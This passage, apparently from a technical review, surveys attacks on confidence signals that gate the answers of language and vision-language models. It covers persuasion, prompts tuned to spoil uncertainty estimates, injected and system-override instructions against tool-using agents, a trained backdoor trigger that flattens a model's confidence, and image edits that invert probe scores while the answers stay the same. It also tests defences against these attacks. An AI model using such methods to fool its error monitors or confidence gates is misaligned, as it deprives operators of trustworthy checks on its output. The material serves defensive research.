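The AUROC results come from one model, one set of questions and one kind of message. Most of the study is exploratory, and neither hypothesis that Tran registered before the initial experiment was confirmed. One predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. On four other models, P(True) also changed by less than 0.03 when the user only asked again. The probe was less consistent, and its average change was negative on three of the four. The rise on unchanged wrong answers replicated on unseen questions only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The disagreement between signals is therefore better supported than any particular pattern,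 and it is too early to treat P(True) as generally resistant to persuasion.

Tran also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could abstain selectively after being asked the same question twice. When a third message offered the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the questions it had answered wrongly both times, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. The offer itself seems to have caused many of the abstentions.

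Retrieved text can lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one, even when the text is true. In a preregistered test on four models, Tran inserted one sentence from a relevant document after the model had answered the same question twice. A sentence with the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one without it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had been answering correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

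### Prompts written to spoil the estimate

Bakman and colleagues placed an instruction to sound certain before each question. Unlike the objections and passages discussed so far, this instruction was designed to mislead a confidence signal. For GPT-4o-mini, an automated search revised the instruction over 15 rounds and kept the version that most degraded the performance of three uncertainty methods on 150 trivia questions.

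The instruction lowered PRR on several datasets. PRR fell most for probability-based methods on GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare several sampled answers were more resistant, even though two of the three methods that guided the search were of this kind. The difference may arise because the instruction makes the wording of both right and wrong answers more predictable, while separate samples still differ on the facts.

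The instruction doesn't change the question, so the correct answer stays the same. The model's answer may still change, and we can't tell which failure occurred from the lower PRR without comparing the model's answers with and without the instruction.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to a prompt that would lower the confidence a model reported while keeping the text similar in meaning. The search needs only query access, since the confidence appears in the reply. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical questions, questions about common misconceptions and questions that require several facts. The table shows results for two of the attacks, averaged over both models, all three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence.

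| | Chosen synonym replacements | Random substitutions, swaps and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in stated confidence | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

The average fall is modest because the attacks failed on most questions. When they worked, confidence fell by about 18 points. Other attacks in the study appended to the prompt a fixed series of words that a search had selected to lower confidence across many questions. The largest reduction in average confidence from any attack was about 30%.

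The format of the request made a large difference to how far confidence fell. When Llama-3-8B rated each step of its reasoning, synonym replacements lowered its average confidence from 83.6 to 66.2 on the questions that require several facts. They lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's average only from 94.7 to 94.4 on the questions about misconceptions when it gave just a letter and a percentage.

The attacks targeted confidence but often changed the answer as well, so the averages combine cases in which only confidence fell with cases in which the answer also changed. A model may have good reason to be less certain about a question with missing or swapped words. Chance may explain part of the drop too, especially when confidence is measured by averaging several random samples. An attacker who tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the lowest reading will usually find one below the original, even if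 the changes have no effect.

These results also show why a confidence score's robustness to random typos is weak evidence that it is safe from attack. Bakman and colleagues made one random set of edits, whereas an attacker can test many similar edits and keep whichever moves the score. Obadinma and Zhu's attacks lowered confidence, which would make a gate withhold more answers. Attacks that raise the confidence of wrong answers would be more dangerous, but that was not the goal of their study. They report that common defences were mostly ineffective or made matters worse.

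### Probes under hostile instructions

A confidence signal can also help detect errors by an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether a probe trained during normal work still recognizes faulty tool calls when an attacker interferes. They used 96 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. They counted a call as correct only if its tool and arguments matched the reference solution.

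The probes were trained only on attack-free runs. Bhandari and Lingthep tested them on other tasks, without an attack and under three kinds of attack: malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads, attempts to override the system's instructions, and poisoned tools. They compared the probes with the entropy and average log-probability of the tool call's tokens, and with agreement among four generated calls. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B, with scores oriented so that higher values indicate errors.

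| Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Log-probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| Poisoned tools | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

Under the system override, the probe's AUROC fell below chance, while the other signals did about as well as they did without an attack, or better. The other two attacks did not lower the probe's AUROC. The override also gave the probe its lowest AUROC in the two other models, but the declines were much smaller, to 0.575 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.621 in a 9-billion-parameter GLM.

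In the main test, only 6 of the 72 comparisons between the probe and another signal were statistically significant. All six involved Qwen2.5-14B under the system override, so they show that the probe clearly failed in that setting, but not that attacks generally disable probes. Bhandari and Lingthep say the cause is unknown.

The probe was also weak, trailing entropy and log-probability in all 12 combinations of model and condition, including those without an attack. It was trained on only about 340 attack-free steps per model, and it used the final layer, which is rarely the best one for a probe. It also read the last token before the tool call, so it predicted errors before the call was written, while entropy and log-probability were computed from the call itself. A probe with more training data and a better position might have done better.

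Token probabilities stayed informative under the system override here, but in Tran's conversations they became much less informative when a user supplied a false answer. A signal's success against one kind of hostile text therefore doesn't reliably predict its success against another. The attacks on the agent could also change which tool it called, so the probe's lower AUROC may reflect new kinds of error rather than different scores for the same calls.

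## Attacks that move the confidence but not the answer

Obadinma and Zhu's attacks often changed the answer along with the stated confidence. An answer-preserving attack is limited to changes that leave the model's answer exactly the same. This keeps each answer's correctness fixed, so any fall in AUROC must come from changes in the confidence scores.

Such an attack is also hard to notice, because it changes only the gate's decisions. Users read the same answers as before, and an operator who checks a sample of them finds the usual accuracy.

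In the six-answer example used to explain AUROC, the correct answers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the wrong ones scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose an attacker alters the inputs without changing the answers, so that the correct ones now score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the wrong ones 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Each correct answer now scores higher than only one wrong answer, the one at 0.2. Three of the nine pairs are in the right order, so AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.33, even though the model still gets three of the six questions right. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 used to accept two answers, both correct, and now accepts only one, which is wrong.

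### Origins in image classification

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes how to alter photographs so that a classifier becomes less confident in its correct labels and more confident in its wrong ones, without changing any of the labels it assigns.

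An attack that changes only a classifier's confidence can alter the picture less than an ordinary attack, because it only has to move the picture closer to or further from the boundary between two categories, not across it. For ResNet50, a widely used network, changing each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the AURC from 0.070 to 0.437, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The attacker had no access to the network's internals and prepared the changes on ten other networks of the same design. The same changes had less effect on networks of other designs. For EfficientNetB0, they raised the AURC from 0.069 to 0.185.

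When the attack had full access to EfficientNetB0, nearly all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The network mislabels about 22% of pictures, so this is close to the worst possible ranking of its predictions by confidence.

More elaborate confidence scores also failed, though some resisted the attack better. Averaging five ResNet50 networks limited the rise in AURC, which went from 0.064 to 0.279. SelectiveNet learns during training which pictures to reject. In one version, the attack raised its error rate on accepted pictures from 0.7% to 8.3%.

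Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attacker needs the true label of every picture, which may be hard to get on a large scale. They suggest using labels from another accurate model instead. Some attackers might not need the true labels at all. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal.

### A backdoor in text models

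Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, applied the idea to language models by tampering with the model instead of the input. They trained in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The trigger made the model spread its probability more evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question, but was meant to keep the original choice slightly ahead. With six options, a perfectly even spread gives each a probability of about 0.17.

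The attack had a success rate of 100% on Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 97.2% on Yi-34B. But Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't show how even the probabilities became. On Mistral, the success rate fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on medical exam questions. The other three models had rates of 100% in the first test and high rates in the second. Further training on 2,000 clean questions did not remove the backdoor from Mistral.

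Zeng and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the answers stayed the same, because they compared accuracy with and without the trigger, and accuracy can stay the same even if individual answers change. They also did not measure whether the trigger made the confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Even if the ranking stayed the same, lowering every score would make a gate with a fixed threshold withhold almost every answer. They limited the attack to multiple choice, partly because uncertainty is harder to define for free text.

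*CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied free-text answers. Altering four text models made detectors that read a single run of the model less reliable, even though the text of the answers was held fixed.

### Identical answers to slightly altered images

The strongest evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about an image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) altered only the image, not the question or the model's weights, and required every character of the written answer to stay the same.

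The experiments covered four models (InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B), three question sets and seven confidence signals, which make 84 combinations. Two of the question sets, GQA and VQAv2, have mostly short open answers, and the third, POPE, has yes-or-no answers. The signals were the probability of the answer's tokens, a P(IK) probe, a SAPLMA probe, CCPS, a variant of CCPS, a combination of several signals, and a probe restricted to the hidden-state directions that most affect the answer's tokens.

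The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. By one measure of visual similarity, it altered an image about as much as cropping it by two pixels and resizing it would. A careful viewer could see the change in a minority of images.

After each attack, the researchers ran the model on the altered image and compared the new answer with the old one. The two matched for 11,959 of 12,000 items, and they excluded the other 41. An automatic judge had labelled the answers right or wrong, and it agreed with a human on 99% of a sample of 300.

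The table gives the median AUROC for each model and question set. The informed attacker knows which answers are correct. The uninformed attacker doesn't, and the researchers tested this attacker only on the P(IK) and SAPLMA probes.

| Model | Questions | Original images | Informed attacker | Uninformed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | GQA | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
| InternVL | VQAv2 | 0.724 | 0.015 | 0.391 |
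| InternVL | POPE | 0.779 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| Molmo | GQA | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| Molmo | VQAv2 | 0.787 | 0.039 | 0.367 |
| Molmo | POPE | 0.795 | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| LLaVA | GQA | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
| LLaVA | VQAv2 | 0.758 | 0.020 | 0.354 |
| LLaVA | POPE | 0.745 | 0.000 | 0.304 |
| Gemma | GQA | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |
| Gemma | VQAv2 | 0.774 | 0.086 | 0.435 |
| Gemma | POPE | 0.733 | 0.008 | 0.362 |

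The informed attacker pushed 83 of the 84 combinations below 0.5, most of them close to zero. A noisier image might justify slightly less confidence in every answer, but it can't justify lowering confidence in the right answers while raising it in the wrong ones.

### What the attacker has to know

The informed attacker's results are an upper bound on the damage. Lowering a correct answer's score or raising a wrong answer's score can never raise AUROC, so the attacker does the most damage by giving every correct answer the lowest score the attack can reach and every wrong answer the highest. An attacker with the same power over the images but no labels will sometimes move a score in the wrong direction and do less damage.

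An AUROC near zero mainly measures how far the attack can move the scores compared with the original gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. The attacker already had the labels and used them to arrange the scores, so the result doesn't mean that the altered images contain a nearly perfect reversed signal of correctness.

The uninformed attacker treats the original confidence as a guess about correctness, lowering high scores and raising low ones. This works because the original confidence was informative. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.81 would reduce it to 0.19. For InternVL on GQA, the attack lowered both probes' AUROC from 0.81 to 0.29. Across all the models and question sets, the two probes ended between 0.26 and 0.46.

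The uninformed attacker needs typical scores from questions outside the test to decide which scores count as high. Only P(IK) and SAPLMA had such a reference set, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not extend the result to the other five signals.

The more realistic figure depends on the scale of the attack. Many of these questions are easy for a person, so someone who submits a single picture can often see whether the model's answer is right. Someone attacking thousands of images would need another way to check the answers, so the uninformed results are a better guide for them.

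If an attack drives the AUROC close to zero, reversing the score would help only on the altered inputs, so the operator would have to know which inputs those were. In the six-answer example, reversal would raise the AUROC on altered inputs from 0.33 to 0.67 but lower it on unaltered inputs from 0.89 to 0.11. Even an operator who could tell them apart would remain vulnerable, because the attack can raise or lower any score. An attacker who learned of the reversal would raise the scores of correct answers and lower those of wrong ones, and the reversed score would again rank wrong answers above correct ones.

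### Pairs that share an answer

In some pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both answers have the same text. For example, a model may say "yes" about two different pictures and be right about only one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues separate these pairs from those with different answers, because the text can't help a confidence signal rank two identical answers.

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if correct answer $i$ scores above wrong answer $j$, one half for a tie, and 0 otherwise. AUROC, written $A$ here, is the average of $s_{ij}$ over all $N$ pairs. If $N_{\text{same}}$ pairs share an answer and $N_{\text{cross}}$ do not, the sum splits into two parts:

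$$A=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{same}}s_{ij}+\sum_{\text{cross}}s_{ij}\right)=\frac{N_{\text{same}}}{N}A_{\text{same}}+\frac{N_{\text{cross}}}{N}A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{cross}}$ are the AUROCs within each group of pairs. Writing $w$ for the share of same-answer pairs gives

$$A=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Suppose the correct attacked answers are "yes" at 0.5, "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 0.3, and the wrong ones are "yes" at 0.8, "no" at 0.6 and "no" at 0.2. Of the nine correct-wrong pairs, four share an answer, and one of those four is in the right order, so $A_{\text{same}}$ is 0.25. Two of the other five are in the right order, so $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.40. The weighted sum is 4/9 × 0.25 + 5/9 × 0.40 = 0.33, as before.

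The formula shows where the ranking comes from, but it holds for any scores, attacked or not, so it can't by itself explain why a signal fails. On the original images, the seven signals had average AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81 on same-answer pairs. They therefore contained some information about correctness beyond the wording of the answer, and the attack could destroy that information.

The one combination that stayed above 0.5 was the restricted probe on Molmo's POPE answers. Same-answer pairs made up 52.5% of the total, and their AUROC under attack was 0.567. The AUROC for the other pairs was 0.467. Together they give

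0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.52

InternVL had nearly the same share of same-answer pairs on POPE as Molmo, 49.8%, but the same kind of probe fell to an AUROC of 0.002 because the attack could move InternVL's scores further. The range of scores the attack could reach for a right answer overlapped with the range for a wrong one in 99.8% of InternVL's same-answer pairs, compared with 35.9% of Molmo's. Molmo's ranges also overlapped relatively little on GQA and VQAv2, but few pairs there shared an answer, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.25.

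Even on POPE, Molmo's restricted probe did poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.67 before the attack and fell to 0.52 under it, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.56, which includes chance. A predictor given only the model's yes-or-no answer did better than the attacked probe, with an AUROC of 0.587.

### Long answers

Long answers almost never repeat, so $w$ is zero and only pairs with different answers remain. To test this case, Khanmohammadi and colleagues prompted three models to write out their reasoning, which produced typical answers of 77 to 97 tokens. They also used Molmo, which writes fairly long answers without such a prompt. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on the original images, then under attack.

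| Model | Token probability | P(IK) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.515 → 0.082 | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 |
| LLaVA | 0.552 → 0.351 | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 |
| Molmo | 0.540 → 0.184 | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 |
| Gemma | 0.627 → 0.331 | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 |

Token probability fell below chance on all four models. On three of them it had started only slightly above chance, between 0.515 and 0.552, but its fall to 0.082 on InternVL shows how easily an attacker can move it. The two probes also fell below chance on Molmo and Gemma. On InternVL and LLaVA they lost at most 0.08 and remained weak but useful.

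The attack had to keep an answer of about 90 tokens unchanged, and only around 3% of the steps in the search for an altered image did so. This restriction may help explain why the attack did less damage than on short answers. It doesn't explain the difference between the models, because that percentage was about the same for all four.

The other obvious explanations don't fit either. Whether a model writes long answers without prompting doesn't explain the difference, because the probes failed both on Molmo, which does, and on Gemma, which had to be prompted. Size doesn't explain it, since the smallest model resisted and the largest did not. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also ruled out the sensitivity of a model's token probabilities to small changes in the image as an explanation. They conclude that the probe scores move further in some models than in others, but this doesn't explain why.

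### Holding the token probabilities nearly fixed

An attack can change a model's token probabilities without changing its answer. Under greedy decoding, the text stays the same as long as each chosen token remains the most probable one, even if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A likelihood score can therefore move while the answer doesn't. It is harder to tell whether a probe's score moves only because the token probabilities have moved.

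Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the attack could change the whole distribution over the vocabulary at each token of the answer. They measured the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where $p$ is the distribution for the original image and $q$ the one for the altered image:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v\in V}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and attacked distributions is zero when they are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If only two tokens were possible, with original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a limit of 0.2 nats would let the attack lower the 0.9 to about 0.62, and a limit of 0.05 nats would let it lower the 0.9 to about 0.78. Without any limit, the attack moved the distribution by as much as 2.6 nats.

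The table gives the SAPLMA probe's AUROC on 100 to 150 items for each model and question set, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Original images | No limit | Limit of 0.2 nats | Limit of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.727 | 0.009 | 0.331 | 0.567 |
| Molmo | 0.789 | 0.017 | 0.403 | 0.611 |
| LLaVA | 0.786 | 0.009 | 0.373 | 0.603 |
| Gemma | 0.752 | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.231 |

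When the change in token probabilities was limited to 0.2 nats, the probe was still below chance in all twelve combinations of model and question set. On average, 62% of the original fall in AUROC remained, compared with 69% for P(IK). At 0.05 nats, 36% of the fall remained for SAPLMA. The attack therefore depends partly on changing the token probabilities, and for three of the models a tight limit prevented most of the fall.

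The Gemma results are the clearest evidence that probe scores can move with little change in token probabilities. Gemma's token probabilities are unusually sensitive to the image. Randomly changing pixels by a single brightness level moved them by 0.11 nats on average, so a limit of 0.2 nats was strict. Under that limit, sampling from Gemma gave results that the researchers couldn't distinguish from those for the original images, but 83% to 93% of the fall in AUROC remained.

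For the other three models, 0.2 nats is a loose limit, 22 to 68 times the effect of the same random change. Results for those models at that limit can't rule out that the probe was following changes in the token probabilities. The evidence for a separate signal therefore comes mainly from one model, and from the two probes that the researchers tested this way.

To connect the attack to the steering results in text models, the researchers measured the average direction in which the altered images had moved the hidden states. They then added this direction to the hidden states while the model processed the original images. The SAPLMA score fell by 0.51 for Molmo and by 0.15 to 0.17 for the other three models. Random directions of equal length lowered it by 0.12 for Molmo and barely lowered it for the others. Adding the same direction also lowered the score when the image was plain grey. A small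 change to an image can thus affect a probe in much the same way as changing the hidden states directly.

### Damage to a gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues based their gate on the combined signal. During both attacks, they kept the threshold that accepts 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images, as an operator unaware of the attack would. One attack targeted token probability and could affect the gate only as a side effect, while the other targeted the gate's score. In both, the attacker knew which answers were correct.

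The side effects were worst for InternVL's answers to POPE, where the attack switched 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted. On a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

The table gives results reweighted to each model's usual accuracy and averaged over the three question sets. The first column gives the accuracy when every answer is accepted, and the others give the accuracy of the answers the gate accepts.

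| Model | No gate | Gate, original images | Gate, attack on token probability | Gate, attack on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 79.7% | 92.7% | 65.7% | 45.6% |
| Molmo | 82.8% | 96.2% | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA | 84.0% | 95.5% | 74.4% | 55.2% |
| Gemma | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 50.2% |

On unaltered images, the gate helped every model. When the attack targeted the gate, accepted answers were less accurate than answers overall in all twelve combinations of model and question set. The attack on token probability had this effect in eight of the twelve. Gemma's gate kept most of its benefit under that attack but lost it under the direct one. Testing a gate only against an attack on another signal can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

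A different threshold would not have solved the problem. With a looser gate that accepted 25% of wrong answers on original images, accuracy among accepted answers in the balanced pool still fell by 23 percentage points on average. With a gate that accepted 53%, it fell by 11 points, but that gate filters little even without the attack. Over all possible thresholds, the average AURC of the combined signal rose from 0.29 to 0.82. When half the answers are wrong, ranking the answers at random gives 0.50 and the worst possible ranking gives about 0.85.

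These figures are for a system where the attacker controls every image. If the attacker controls only a few, the gate still works normally on the rest, and average accuracy falls much less. The attack can still succeed if the attacker wants only one particular wrong answer accepted, such as a misreading of a document that the system should have sent to a person.

### Access, and the signals left untested

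The attack needs white-box access to the model and control over the image. Anyone can have both when a system uses a model with public weights and accepts images from users. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that images prepared for one model had little effect on another, and that no single alteration worked across images, so the attacker has to prepare each image separately. In older work on classifiers, changes prepared on other networks did serious damage. Keeping the weights private is therefore likely to give more protection here than it did for classifiers, at least against this form of the attack.

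All of the probes read the final layer, which the researchers chose in advance. Probes on text models usually work better at a middle layer, and the study doesn't show whether middle-layer probes would be harder to manipulate. It also leaves out measures that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy. The attack fixed only the answer from greedy decoding, so agreement among sampled answers could have risen or fallen. In the test that limited the change in Gemma's token probabilities to 0.2 nats, the samples barely changed while the probe failed, which suggests that agreement might have survived. Without the limit, the attacker would have much more room to change the samples.

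It is also unclear how far the results apply to text-only models. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but has to replace, add or remove whole tokens in a prompt, which often changes the answer. Attacks that keep a text model's answer fixed have mostly altered the model itself, so the attacker also has to get the tampered model deployed.

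## Defences: sturdier probes, cleaned inputs and a second model

A defended confidence signal must separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary inputs and keep its AUROC above 0.5 against an attacker who knows about the defence. No attacker can manipulate a gate that gives every answer the same score, but such a gate is useless because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. An undefended probe can have an AUROC of 0.8 on ordinary inputs and lose it under attack.

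The value of a test depends on how the attacker prepares the input. In a transferred attack, the attacker targets something other than the defended signal, such as the same probe without its defence, and hopes the result still works. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for an input that works with the defence in place. If the operator blurs every image before the model reads it, the attacker also blurs each candidate image and looks for a change that survives. A defence can withstand a transferred attack simply because the attack targeted something else, as Gemma's gate largely did when the attack targeted token probability.

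Nearly all the experiments below that test defences against attacks use vision-language models or image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about text-only models.

### Training a probe to resist

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained new probes on the hidden states of their four vision-language models and included attacked images in the training. The quantity they minimized has two parts:

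$$\text{prediction error on original images}+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x'\in P_i}\left|c(x')-c(x_i)\right|$$

Here $c$ is the probe's score, and $P_i$ is a pool of altered versions of image $x_i$ that leave the model's answer unchanged. The second part penalizes the largest change in score that any image in the pool causes. The researchers rebuilt the pools at intervals so that the images targeted the probe as it changed. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping the score stable.

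They then attacked each finished probe directly, using knowledge of which answers were correct. Each cell shows the AUROC on original images, then under attack. The first three columns show the most informative of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and the last shows the mean of all twelve.

| $\beta$ | Gemma, POPE | LLaVA, POPE | Gemma, VQAv2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.865 → 0.061 | 0.818 → 0.290 | 0.706 → 0.238 | 0.742 → 0.174 |
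| 1 | 0.862 → 0.059 | 0.828 → 0.194 | 0.724 → 0.359 | 0.729 → 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.829 → 0.103 | 0.827 → 0.190 | 0.713 → 0.540 | 0.701 → 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.629 → 0.385 | 0.768 → 0.544 | 0.670 → 0.537 | 0.650 → 0.395 |

On Gemma's POPE answers, the strongest penalty raised the probe's AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385, which is still worse than guessing. It also lowered the AUROC on ordinary images from 0.865 to 0.629, removing most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

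Before training, the researchers set two criteria for success. A probe's AUROC had to exceed 0.55 under attack, and its AUROC on original images had to beat that of a predictor that uses only the text of the answer and can exploit, for example, how often "yes" is correct. No probe met both criteria in any of the twelve combinations. The LLaVA probe on POPE came closest, averaging 0.755 on original images and 0.536 under attack over three training runs.

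The loss in clean AUROC that came with greater robustness varied. On Gemma's VQAv2 answers, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 3 more than doubled the attacked AUROC without lowering the clean one. The finding that no tested probe passed is therefore better supported than the general claim that a probe gains robustness only by losing information.

### Why a probe can only look away

There is still good reason to expect such a trade-off when the model is frozen. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first averages 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second averages 0.25 and −0.25. Both contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can shift the first coordinate by 2 in either direction but can't move the second.

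A probe that reads only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92 on original images and 0.08 under attack. A probe that reads only the second scores 0.64 in both cases. Training can change the weight a probe gives each coordinate, but not how much information the coordinate contains or how far an altered image moves it. A probe can therefore become less sensitive to the attack only by relying less on the first coordinate, which is also the more informative one.

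Khanmohammadi and colleagues had earlier tried this directly by building a probe restricted to the directions the attack moved least. That probe also lost the information that had made the original useful, so the failure doesn't depend on one training method.

Retraining the model could change the hidden states. The part of the model that processes images might learn to respond less to small pixel changes, or to store information about correctness in directions that are harder to move. The researchers did not test this, so their results don't settle whether a robust signal is possible.

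Even for frozen models, better training might help. Eleven of the twelve combinations used a weaker attack during training than during testing, which may have limited their probes' robustness. The twelfth used a stronger training attack and still reached only 0.517. Training can also reduce the penalty by squeezing all of a probe's scores closer together, which changes neither AUROC. Penalizing changes in the ranking might work better.

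### What a guarantee would require

A mathematical limit on how far scores can move would be better than evidence that a defence survives a particular attack. If no permitted change to an image could move a score by more than $\gamma$, a right answer that started more than $2\gamma$ above a wrong one would stay above it. The AUROC under attack would then be at least the share of right-wrong pairs that started with the right answer ahead by more than $2\gamma$.

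In the six-answer example, the right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer scores more than 0.16 above the wrong one in six of the nine pairs, so if an attacker can move each score by at most 0.08, the AUROC is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.67. If each score can move by 0.15, the guarantee falls to 0.44, which is below the 0.5 expected from chance.

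None of the seven signals that Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked meets such a limit. For the SAPLMA probe on LLaVA's GQA answers, scores could move by at most 0.12 before the guaranteed AUROC fell below that of a predictor using only the answer's text. The attack moved them by 0.355 on average across the items where it found a usable change. A signal that misses the limit may still work, since a few scores can move a long way without ruining the ranking, but an operator has to rely on tests instead of a proof.

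### Cleaning the image

An operator can keep the same probe and try to remove the attacker's changes from the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried five simple filters on attacked images. For each filter, they measured how much of the attack's range remained and how often the filter corrupted the model's own answers. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest P(IK) scores the attack could reach without changing the answer. The table gives medians.

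| Filter | Range remaining | Answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 48% | 17% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 68% | 16% |
| Blur | 71% | 11% |
| Cropping and resizing | 78% | 8% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 96% | 13% |

The strongest filter removed about half of the range, which may not be enough. On LLaVA's GQA answers, right answers had an average P(IK) score 0.354 higher than wrong ones before the attack, and the attack moved the scores it could affect by 0.451. At the median rate, compression would reduce that movement to about 0.22. An attacker could still reverse the average gap by lowering a right answer's score and raising a wrong one's by 0.22 each, a combined shift of about 0.44.

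These results also come from a transferred attack, because the attacker did not know about the filter. An adaptive attacker would probably keep more of the range. Compression is therefore at best a partial defence, and it damages about one answer in six.

### Smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the scores. The noise should stop a carefully tuned change to the pixels from working. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested smoothing on the SAPLMA probe. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

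| Model and questions | Noise | Original images | Transferred attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, GQA | none | 0.851 | | 0.143 |
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.16 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL, GQA | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

Smoothing at the higher noise level looks like an excellent defence against the transferred attack. It lowered LLaVA's AUROC on original GQA images by 0.043, and the attack then lowered it by only another 0.024.

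The adaptive attacker used expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker drew eight random noise patterns and looked for a change to the image that worked well on average across them. The AUROC fell to 0.200, hardly better than the same probe's 0.143 without smoothing. Random noise therefore gives little protection when the attacker can simulate it.

The researchers did not run the adaptive test on Molmo or Gemma. Results from three combinations of model and question set show that smoothing can fail, but not that it always will.

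### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

Another defence tries to detect manipulated inputs by altering them slightly and watching the output. It resembles CCPS, which nudges hidden states, except that the changes are made to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied it in image classifiers. They applied six mild changes to each picture, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blurring and JPEG compression. With $S$ for the share of changes that leave the predicted label the same and $D$ for the average change in the top probability, their consistency score is

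$$C=\tfrac12S+\tfrac12(1-D)$$

If four of the six changes leave the label alone and the top probability moves by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.78.

On unaltered pictures, the score helped separate right from wrong predictions, but less well than the classifier's top probability. Across 16 classifiers built on convolutional networks, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the top probability. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

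Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. If $m$ is the gap between the two largest logits and $\Delta$ is the change in all the logits, the label can flip only if

$$m\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With a gap of 3, for example, the logits have to move by at least 2.12. The consistency score can therefore add information beyond the gap only if the logits move by different amounts for right and wrong predictions with the same gap. Among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.515. Most of what the score measures is already in the gap, which takes no extra computation.

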